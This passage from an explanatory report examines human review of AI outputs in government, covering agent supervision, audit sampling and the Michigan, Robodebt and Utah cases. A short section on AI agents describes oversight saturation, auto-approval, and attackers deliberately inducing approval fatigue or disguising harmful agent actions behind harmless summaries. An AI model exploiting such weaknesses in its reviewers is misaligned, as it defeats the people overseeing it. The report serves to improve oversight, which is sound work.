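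If the tool's confidence had no connection with its accuracy, only 1,500 errors would reach the reviewers. This can happen with language models. The Department for Transport found that its consultation tool was almost certain of every label, right or wrong. A model can also assign a high probability to every sentence in a summary that leaves out most of what matters. In Ruth Allen's case, "The claimant can walk 200 metres" came almost straight from the letter, so it probably would not have received a low confidence score.

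Selecting cases by risk avoids some of this, because an office can require a person to examine every refusal, regardless of the tool's confidence level. It fails when the office relies on software to identify the risk. If DWP's scanner misses an urgent letter, the letter goes in with the ordinary post, where staff have no particular reason to hurry.

The office could estimate how many errors bypass its reviewers by checking a random sample of the unrouted outputs. In the example above, about 1.9% of those 950,000 outputs are wrong. Checking 1,000 of them carefully would take 250 hours and find about 19 errors, enough to show that the tool was making thousands of high-confidence errors. DWP does something similar when it sends staff a random selection of low-risk requests for advances. Without such a sample, the office could mistake a good catch rate among doubtful cases for a good catch rate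 overall.

### Reviewers who no longer do the work

Officials learn to spot a bad summary by reading a lot of original documents. If the tool takes over the reading, experienced officials get out of practice and new ones may never learn. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same is now happening with AI. They cite studies that link long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and poorer recognition of mistakes, but this is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from tasks unlike casework, such as writing essays. Spatola's own research is more relevant. He reports that systems that gave people direct answers led them to rely on the system more over time, and that they were less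 able to detect even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance.

A short pilot could easily miss this. Officials who try a summarising tool for two months have already spent years reading transcripts, so the share of errors they catch may be a poor predictor of the share caught by a recruit who has used summaries since the first day.

An office can preserve the skill by having officials do some cases without the tool, though this takes more time. The asylum pilot saved 23 minutes per transcript. If officials read one transcript in ten without a summary, the average saving falls to just under 21 minutes. In return, the department keeps people who can judge a summary and gets a steady supply of unaided work to compare with the tool's. The lost time seems small, but it is hard to justify under a savings target because it shows up immediately, while the loss of skill takes years to appear.

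### Supervising AI agents

The workload grows again when software takes actions as well as producing text. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out in steps, such as searching records, changing a file and sending a message. If an agent took ten actions on each of a million claims and a person spent two minutes approving each action, the office would need 208 reviewers instead of 21.

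One person may also supervise several agents. Suppose each agent asks for approval 30 times an hour and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Checking the requests from four agents would take the supervisor the whole hour, and with eight agents the supervisor would have only 15 seconds per check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure.

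Many software developers who use AI agents have stopped approving each step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a routine-looking command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often users approve actions carelessly without harm.

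According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the agent developers Anthropic and Perplexity both identify "approval fatigue" as a core weakness, because people who see constant prompts start to approve them without scrutiny. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately, or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

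Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise AI agents. Twelve worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, so the group is not typical even of developers. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A benefits official might similarly assume that a decision letter is right because the system found no blank fields.

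Besides checking finished work, the developers set limits before an agent started, agreed a plan with it and watched some of its actions as they happened. A benefits office could likewise prevent an agent from sending a refusal by itself, whatever its plan. An official could then examine one important action instead of ten small ones, but would still need to read the consultant's letter. An agent that misread the letter early on could carry out every later step correctly and still refuse someone who is entitled to the benefit.

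## Checks made after the fact: audits, appeals and complaints

An office that can't examine every AI output before it takes effect can still examine some decisions later. In an audit, the office or an outside body checks some finished cases for mistakes. In an appeal, the person affected asks someone who can change the decision to reconsider it. In a complaint, someone reports bad treatment or a suspected fault to a manager, regulator or ombudsman, who can investigate but often cannot replace the decision.

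Under the ICO's draft guidance, audits, appeals and complaints come too late to count as meaningful human involvement in the original decision. They also come too late to prevent the first harm. If Ruth Allen wins her appeal after five months, the benefits office can pay her what it owes, but she may already have borrowed money or fallen behind on her rent. A successful appeal helps even less if the Home Office has already removed the person from the country.

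### Who finds the error

An audit helps the people whose cases the auditor picks. If the auditor examines one decision in 100 and corrects the mistakes, the other 99% of people who received wrong decisions gain nothing unless the office looks for similar cases.

Appeals can correct errors only for people who file them. Those people have to read the decision letter, believe they can win, meet the deadline and perhaps find a lawyer. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 1% of the others do, the tribunal hears 140 appeals and should allow 50. A critic could correctly say that 36% of appeals succeed, and the office could correctly say that tribunals overturn only 0.5% of its refusals, but neither figure is close to the true error rate of 10%.

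People also rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour. Appeals may reveal that a fraud tool flags honest claimants, but they won't reveal the fraudsters it misses.

A complaint usually takes less effort than an appeal, but the person must first suspect that something went wrong. If Ruth's refusal letter had not mentioned her walking distance, she might have assumed that she didn't qualify. Asylum claimants who don't know that the Home Office uses AI to summarise interviews have no reason to ask for the summary of theirs. They can still appeal against the refusal, and a judge who reads the transcript may correct the decision, but the tool can keep making the same mistake if nobody traces it to the summary.

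### How much a sample can rule out

Audits have one great advantage over appeals and complaints, which is that the auditor can choose cases at random. If a share *p* of all decisions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains no wrong ones is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

An auditor who finds no errors may have been lucky. The usual approach is to calculate the highest error rate at which a clean sample would still have a 5% chance of occurring. For a sample of *n* cases, that rate is roughly 3/*n*. A clean sample of 100 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, and a clean sample of 300 with a rate of up to about 1%, which would mean 10,000 wrong decisions in a caseload of a million.

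The same expression gives the number of cases an auditor needs for a 95% chance of meeting at least one error:

| True error rate | Cases needed | Hours at 15 minutes per case | Expected cases from a group that makes up 2% of the caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 15 | 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 75 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 | 60 |

At 15 minutes per case, one person could check a sample of 299 cases in two weeks, whereas reviewing a million outputs would take 156 people a year. The size of the caseload barely affects the sample size needed, provided the caseload is much larger than the sample.

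The sample gives much weaker evidence about small groups. If the auditor finds no errors among the six people from the 2% group, the error rate for that group could be as high as 39%. (The 3/*n* shortcut, which is inaccurate for very small samples, would give 50%.) A random sample would need about 15,000 cases to include 299 from the group. Drawing 299 cases directly from the group is far easier, but the office can do this only if it records who belongs to the group.

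The table also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If 1% of cases contain an error, an auditor who notices 80% of errors needs to check 373 cases, rather than 299, for a 95% chance of finding one. An auditor who compares the decision letter with the AI summary but never opens the source material may miss every omission in the summary, even after checking 3,000 cases. Readers also need the sample size to use these formulas, and the Home Office did not publish it for the dip-sample in its asylum pilot.

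### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a system in which human review starts before the decision and later moves after it. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first-time prescriptions for acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription within about 15 minutes. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

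1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before it reaches the patient.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates.

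To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

A human is in the loop only in the first stage. In the second, every patient still gets a review, but may have used the wrong treatment for a week by then. That is probably tolerable for acne, which the company chose because it is low-risk and doctors understand it well, but it would not be for a drug that can do serious harm in one dose.

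If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be 0.6%. The real risk is almost certainly much lower, but the evidence for that comes from decades of experience with acne treatments, not the pilot. The pilot is also weak evidence about small groups. If the face scan works badly on a skin type that 2% of patients have, the first 500 patients will include about ten of them. Even if all ten get suitable prescriptions, the error rate for that group could be as high as 26%.

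The 95% target allows more disagreement than it may seem to. If physicians disagree with exactly five of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. The result also depends on how the company counts agreement when two physicians review each case. If each physician agrees with the AI 95% of the time and their disagreements are unrelated, both will agree with it in about 90% of cases, and at least one will agree in nearly all of them.

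Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. When a physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. With those second reviews counted, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Whether the tool would meet a 95% target therefore depends on which figure is used. The sample was small, and the reviewers were the company's own physicians, who could see the AI's recommendations and may have been influenced by them. Utah has started an independent review.

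The later stages save the most time but protect individual patients the least. If Nolla's AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were unsuitable, the monthly sample of 100 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten unsuitable prescriptions, but would miss nine of them on average. The review of side effects should catch some of the rest, but it is less likely to help someone whose rash is not acne and who simply doesn't get better. Patients who suspect a mistake can easily complain, because they can message a physician at no extra cost.

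Patients also know that an AI issued their prescription, unlike asylum claimants whose interviews an AI has summarised. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's outputs. The threat of lawsuits gives Nolla a reason to check more than the minimum, although a lawsuit is also a check after the fact.

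A lack of reported harm is reassuring only if someone would have noticed and reported any harm that occurred. About three months into the renewal pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a practitioner was still authorising every request then, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the tool would be safe if physicians checked only a sample. The office wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions.

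### Michigan's MiDAS

In Michigan, appeals were the main protection against a fraud-detection system that was usually wrong. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud by unemployment claimants. When a claimant's account conflicted with an employer's, the software could find the claimant guilty of fraud and impose a penalty without human involvement. In other cases, it referred the suspected fraud to an investigator.

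Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, who worked part-time while on benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

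Steve Gray, who ran a University of Michigan legal clinic for unemployed people, said in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) that the state demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the overpayment. Someone who had received $100 too much therefore owed $500.

The agency later went back through all the fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

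| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the roughly 44,000 reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They still owed that money, but not the penalty for fraud, which is four times the debt.

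The investigators' cases went wrong about half as often, but the comparison cannot show how much the investigators helped, because MiDAS may have sent them a different sort of case. They still got 44% wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why. Partway through the review, 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement came from one practice, averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter.

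Suppose someone is out of work for seven weeks, then finds a job and earns $6,000 in the remaining six weeks of the quarter. Averaging spreads the money over all 13 weeks, at about $460 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming benefits. An investigator who checks the arithmetic will find no error. Investigators could have made these errors without automation bias or a lack of time, because they were following the agency's own practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Some of the reversals also happened because proof was missing, and don't show that the claimant was innocent, since the agency dropped these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown.

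Only about one case in 14 was resolved on appeal (4,955 cases, compared with 62,784 that nobody appealed). Those who did appeal usually won. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding confirmed. The often-repeated error rate of 92% comes from this finding, so it describes only people who chose to appeal. Another well-known figure, 93%, came from a state review of decisions made by the computer alone. The review had covered 22,427 cases when the Associated Press (2017) reported that figure. The final figure for these decisions was 85%.

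Many people did not appeal because they did not know they had been accused. In a later lawsuit, claimants said the agency had sent its questionnaires only to their online accounts, with no letter or email. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court assumed this was true in deciding whether the case could go ahead. One of the claimants, Teddy Broe, had stopped using his account once his benefits ended. The agency ruled against him in July 2014, he wrote to appeal in April 2015, and the agency took his tax refunds the next month. It first rejected his appeal as too late, and did not rule in his favour until November 2015.

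Grant Bauserman's appeal succeeded, but nothing stopped the state unemployment agency from collecting money from him while it was pending. The agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested through its website before the deadline. The case went to the state's hearing system, which sent it back to the agency. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015 and accepted in September that he had done nothing wrong. Delays were common, and the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

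The earlier automatic decisions remained in dispute after the state stopped making new ones. The governor's office argued that state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old, according to Michigan Public (2016). Sander Levin, a member of Congress who had taken up the issue, replied that the US Department of Labor disagreed in cases where the state had not followed federal rules. The agency finished its review in August 2017 and was refunding $20.8 million. The appeals system had served people worst when they never received the notice and took over a year to find out about it. In October 2017, Gray said the agency was still fighting these people.

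Bauserman sued in September 2015. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 of the roughly 40,000 people the state had wrongly accused share the money, Bridge Michigan reports. The settlement covers only people who had to pay, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to defend themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

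### Appeals that did not stop the scheme

In Australia, a tribunal identified the fault in a similar scheme early on, but the government kept it running for more than two and a half years afterwards. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual income from tax records. Like Michigan's agency, it used averages, spreading the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights. It treated any shortfall in a person's reports as a debt unless they could show what they had really earned. The calculation was simple arithmetic and involved no machine learning.

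Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that an average did not prove a debt. Later rulings against the department each cancelled or sent back one person's debt, but the department kept raising debts against other people in the same way. It did not use its right to challenge Carney's reasoning at the tribunal's higher level, which publishes its decisions. The lower level's decisions on welfare were not public, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning that the argument had worked.

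Complaints did not stop Robodebt either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and more help for people, but did not decide whether averaging was lawful. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, as it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement.

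In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, by contrast, the courts upheld a harsh repayment rule for years. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model to help choose which benefit applications to check, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could demand back a whole year's childcare money over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry criticised the courts along with ministers and officials, and the government resigned the following month.

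Even a more generous court might have missed the model's role. A judge hearing a parent's appeal looks at whether the parent owes the money, and may never consider why the tax authority picked that parent's file and not a neighbour's with the same missing signature.

### Patterns that no single case reveals

Audits can reveal patterns that careful review of individual cases cannot. An official who examines one request for a Universal Credit advance cannot tell that the model flags non-UK nationals disproportionately, because each flag may look reasonable. DWP found the difference by comparing thousands of requests. Similarly, a Michigan investigator with one file saw a plausible calculation, but the agency's review of thousands of files showed that the same calculation accounted for most of the reversals.

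Audits work only if the auditor tests decisions against something other than the office's own rules. If an auditor of MiDAS had checked only whether investigators averaged wages correctly, most investigators would have passed. To find the fault, the auditor would have had to ask employers what people earned each week, or check whether the law allowed averaging at all.

The audit must also include enough people from the group that the tool treats badly. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of English forms wrong and 6% of Welsh ones, and 2% of claimants write in Welsh. A random sample of 300 would contain about six Welsh forms, and the classifier would have a 69% chance of getting all six right. If the auditor instead took 300 forms in each language, they would expect to find about 18 errors in Welsh and six in English, a gap that would be hard to attribute to chance.

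Random audits will probably miss very rare errors unless the sample is very large. If DWP's letter scanner overlooked a suicide risk in one letter out of 10,000, an auditor would need to read about 30,000 random letters for a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. DWP would do better to test the scanner on letters it knows contain a suicide risk.

Appeals and complaints can also reveal patterns if somebody collects them. Gray noticed problems with MiDAS because his clinic saw one claimant after another. In 2015 he and a fellow professor sent a report to the US Department of Labor. According to Michigan Public (2015), one of their concerns was that MiDAS could send a person five or six notices where staff would once have sent one, and then add a fraud accusation for each. The tribunal in Australia had also seen enough cases to recognise the common fault, but it had no power to reopen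 the debts of people who had not appealed.

Whoever finds a pattern therefore needs a way to stop the tool and have the office reopen past cases. Michigan eventually did both, but only after the automatic decisions had run for 22 months. Because 85% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, checking just ten of them at random against employers' weekly records in the first month would probably have turned up eight or nine that the agency could not defend.

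## Whether to repair human review or rely on institutions instead

Michigan did not have to show that its fraud system worked before switching it on. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that governments should have to produce evidence before they use an algorithm, and that relying on human reviewers lets them avoid doing so.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. His argument runs as follows:

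1. These policies rely on people to protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and rigidity.
2. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do this.
3. The policies therefore create false confidence, so agencies can adopt flawed tools with less scrutiny.
4. They also shift blame from the leaders and suppliers who choose and design the tools to the front-line staff who operate them.
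5. Before using a tool, an agency should therefore have to justify it with evidence, including evidence that people can oversee it, and win public approval.

Green calls the last step institutional oversight. Bodies above the individual reviewer decide whether to use a system at all, and on what evidence.

He does not want to remove people from decisions. Under his proposal, an agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the tool is, then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool has passed rigorous tests, software could do most of the work, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is unreliable, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could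 add the tool only if research showed it improved their decisions.

To find that out, the agency would run experiments, first with members of the public, who are quick to recruit, and then with the officials who would use the tool. It would publish the results in a report for the public or an elected body to approve or reject. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

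The idea still has supporters. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a policy memo for American states, argues that too many leaders decide how to use AI without first deciding whether they should.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can be blamed for a failure over which they had little control. She calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

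One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted, and newspapers blamed human error.

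Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the designers had given them a misleading control panel, and managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging. Someone who looks only at the operators' last action will miss both causes.

The official in the hypothetical case of Ruth Allen is in a similar position. The official signed the refusal and had the consultant's letter on file, so a manager could easily call the mistake carelessness, even though someone else, who signed nothing, put the AI summary at the top of the file and allowed three minutes per case.

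### Can people do the job?

Much of Green's evidence for his second premise comes from policing and the courts, where some officials follow bad advice and others reject good advice. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often override advice to release defendants, and several studies found that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

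Later research on other tasks supports the same conclusion. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that when the AI's label was wrong, experienced tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for members of the public. People who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

But many of Green's examples involve predictions, and a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. This is less true of summaries, because an official can check a statement such as "The claimant can walk 200 metres" against the original letter more easily than they could write the summary, although finding what the summary omits is much harder.

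People can also catch some of an AI's errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos, first by themselves and then with an AI judge's scores in view. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. Participants caught 44% of these planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. Where the AI's scores were unaltered, seeing its assessment brought participants closer to the reference answers, though the researcher who set those answers had also seen the AI's comments.

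A catch rate of 44% is a poor safeguard on its own, but it is high enough to show that Green's premise is too broad as a claim about what people can do. The premise is much stronger as a default assumption. Green would treat human oversight as ineffective until an agency shows otherwise, which seems right because catch rates vary too much between tasks for an agency to rely on one from somebody else's experiment.

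### Does human review excuse bad tools?

Green's main example of false confidence is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the tool's errors and biases but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The court relied on discretion to avoid deciding whether COMPAS was good enough to change sentences.

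This shows that agencies can use human review as a substitute for scrutinizing a tool, but it doesn't show how often they would otherwise have rejected the tool. Michigan let its software find people guilty of fraud without any human involvement, so governments can adopt a bad system without the reassurance of a reviewer. The premise is most persuasive where the rules reward an agency for saying that a person decides, as when American agencies moved tools out of the high-impact category. People can also sincerely believe the reassurance, as the ICO found among employers who used automated recruitment tools.

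Green illustrates the problem of blame with the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had not chosen this tool, and even a careful detective would have struggled to use it well.

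Blame sometimes reaches political leaders, as it did when the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair. But blame for a single wrong decision is probably more likely to fall on the person who signed it, because nobody has yet looked for a pattern of errors.

### Reasons to keep a person that have nothing to do with accuracy

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth having for other reasons. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) connects human oversight with empathy and accountability as well as with correcting bias. In its example, a teacher notices that a student keeps doing badly, talks to them and learns that they are caring for siblings at home. The teacher can then extend a deadline, which a fixed marking rule would not allow.

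Ruth could tell an official what her bad days are like, and the official could ask questions, use discretion and explain the result. Many people would see this as part of treating her with dignity, even if software made slightly fewer mistakes over a thousand claims. Green largely agrees, since he would keep people in charge of decisions that need discretion.

However, this argument is for having a person hear and decide the case. It gives no reason to think that person will notice a faulty summary. If the official reads only the summary, Ruth gets neither a hearing nor an effective check.

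The accountability argument has a different weakness. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a court cannot hold an AI system liable, because it has no legal personality, and that human oversight helps to identify someone who can answer for its mistakes. Elish worries that this will be the wrong person. A public body can also be sued, and it has far more control over the tool than the official does. Naming an official is compatible with holding the public body responsible, provided the body cannot use the official's signature as its defence.

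### Institutions can rubber-stamp too

Institutional oversight fails if the people doing it have no power. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator used the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

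Institutions can also run out of time. Naito argues that overloaded bodies keep approving submissions but stop examining them. They may approve submissions in batches, or go by the applicant's reputation instead of the content. A city council with 40 AI reports on its agenda could easily do both. The paperwork for most of America's high-impact systems lacked some of the required information, which suggests that agencies also struggle to supply the evidence for review.

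Still, an institution has a great advantage over a reviewer because it can examine a tool once, before the tool produces any outputs. If a panel spends 500 hours on a tool that will produce a million outputs, it spends less than two seconds per output. No reviewer could check a medical letter in that time, but 500 hours is enough to test the tool properly. The panel needs independence and the power to reject the tool, which are difficult to secure, but it does not need hundreds of staff.

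An official who has a letter can notice that its summary left out "under 50 metres on most days", which a panel cannot do, but even careful reading won't establish whether the department should have bought the tool. The EDPS therefore recommends that institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment, complement human oversight. It also says governments should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights rather than rely on reviewers to correct them.

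Green's proposal also depends on good human review when people and software share a decision, because the agency has to show that the people can do their part. It is therefore useful to know which changes improve human review.

### Judging before seeing the output

Having officials note a conclusion from the letter before they open the summary is what researchers call a cognitive forcing function. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations, at least in one-off decisions. But in an experiment where 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such steps failed, particularly among participants who were less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking.

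The method also uses up the time that a summary saves. The EDPS suggests it for tasks that are not urgent, partly to detect automation bias. If an official writes "under 50 metres", sees the summary and changes the entry to "200 metres", the department has a record of the summary's influence. The department could use the method on a random tenth of cases to detect this influence and still keep most of the time savings.

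### Links to the source

In a question-answering study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people relied less on wrong answers when the language model listed its sources. The list did not explain how the sources supported the answer, so people still had to judge that themselves. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that a citation lets a reader open the source but does not show which parts of the summary are most likely to be wrong.

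Links probably work better than explanations because they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the output took less effort than doing the task unaided. An explanation that is merely easy to read can do harm. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

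A link that opens the right page and highlights the right sentence is therefore an easy and worthwhile improvement to any summarising tool, though it cannot show what the summary leaves out.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Staff using the Home Office's immigration tool and Poland's profiling system were asked to give a reason only when they disagreed with the system, which made agreement easier. Asking for a reason either way would remove that difference. There is little direct evidence that this repair works, and officials who must write a reason 200 times a week will soon use stock phrases.

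The reason would be more useful if the official had to cite specific evidence. An auditor can't check "consistent with medical evidence", but can check "letter, page 2: under 50 metres on most days" in seconds, and the official has to open the letter to write it. ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to log what reviewers considered in reaching their final decision and any challenge they made to the system.

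Green mentions a practice that discourages overrides instead, by requiring staff to get a supervisor's approval and give a written justification for each one. He wants researchers to evaluate it. It could help in offices where most overrides are mistakes, as may be true of some American courts, and do harm where reviewers already accept too many of the AI's recommendations. A department cannot choose sensibly between the two designs until it has measured how often its reviewers wrongly override the AI and how often they wrongly accept its recommendations.

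### Planted errors

Airport security software tests screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then immediately showing them whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends this method to keep reviewers of automated decisions alert. The ICO lists a similar test, which it calls mystery shopping, as an option for organisations to consider.

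In *EduPanel*, Dong and colleagues planted errors by altering 34 of the AI's 120 scores. They altered no more than three scores per video and made each at least two points too high or too low on a five-point scale. They later discarded eight because the right answer was unclear or could not be found in the video. An agency should likewise expect to discard some of its planted errors, and should have specialists confirm that each one is an error.

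The result can easily overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. More than a quarter of the scores in that study were altered, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Officials probably also catch a larger share of blatant errors than of subtle ones, as did almost all the AI systems that *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested on scientific papers with inserted mistakes. An agency could therefore get almost any catch rate it liked by choosing which errors to plant. It would do better to copy real mistakes that auditors have found, in realistic proportions, and to include omissions.

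Planting an error in a live case is also dangerous if nobody removes it before the decision. Planting errors in closed cases avoids this danger, provided the cases look like the rest of the official's work.

### A second reviewer

The EDPS distinguishes between a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision and two reviewers who work separately. Working separately is safer for catching errors, because a reviewer who sees a colleague's decision can defer to it, just as they can defer to the AI's output. In the Department for Transport's tests, researchers agreed far more often when one of them could see the other's labels.

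How the reviewers settle disagreements matters even more. Suppose a tool is wrong 9% of the time, and each reviewer catches half of its errors but overrides 2% of its correct outputs. One reviewer reduces the error rate to 6.3%. If two work independently and either can override the tool, they catch 75% of its errors but also override nearly 4% of its correct outputs, so the error rate falls only to 5.9%, for twice the review work. If they instead check the source material whenever they disagree, and always settle the disagreement correctly, the error rate falls to about 2.3%.

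That is the best case. Reviewers who have the same training and read the same misleading summary will tend to miss the same errors, so a department should not assume their mistakes are independent.

### Protected time and bearable work

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time for the particular judgement they must make and ensuring they can override a system without fearing the consequences. A department could protect that time by exempting reviewers from productivity targets or by basing their caseload on measured reading times.

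More time may not help if the work is dull and seems pointless. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. In discussions afterwards, they said they wanted a clearer role, more insight into how the AI worked, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers.

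*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these ideas in a longer study of a real job, following eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors could manage the workload, but they found the work repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also did not know whether their feedback changed anything.

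The researchers then let the tutors filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other and send messages to students. They also changed the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' feedback. The filter made the work less monotonous and sharing created some sense of community, but the tutors remained unsure about their impact. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot solve this unless corrections visibly change the system.

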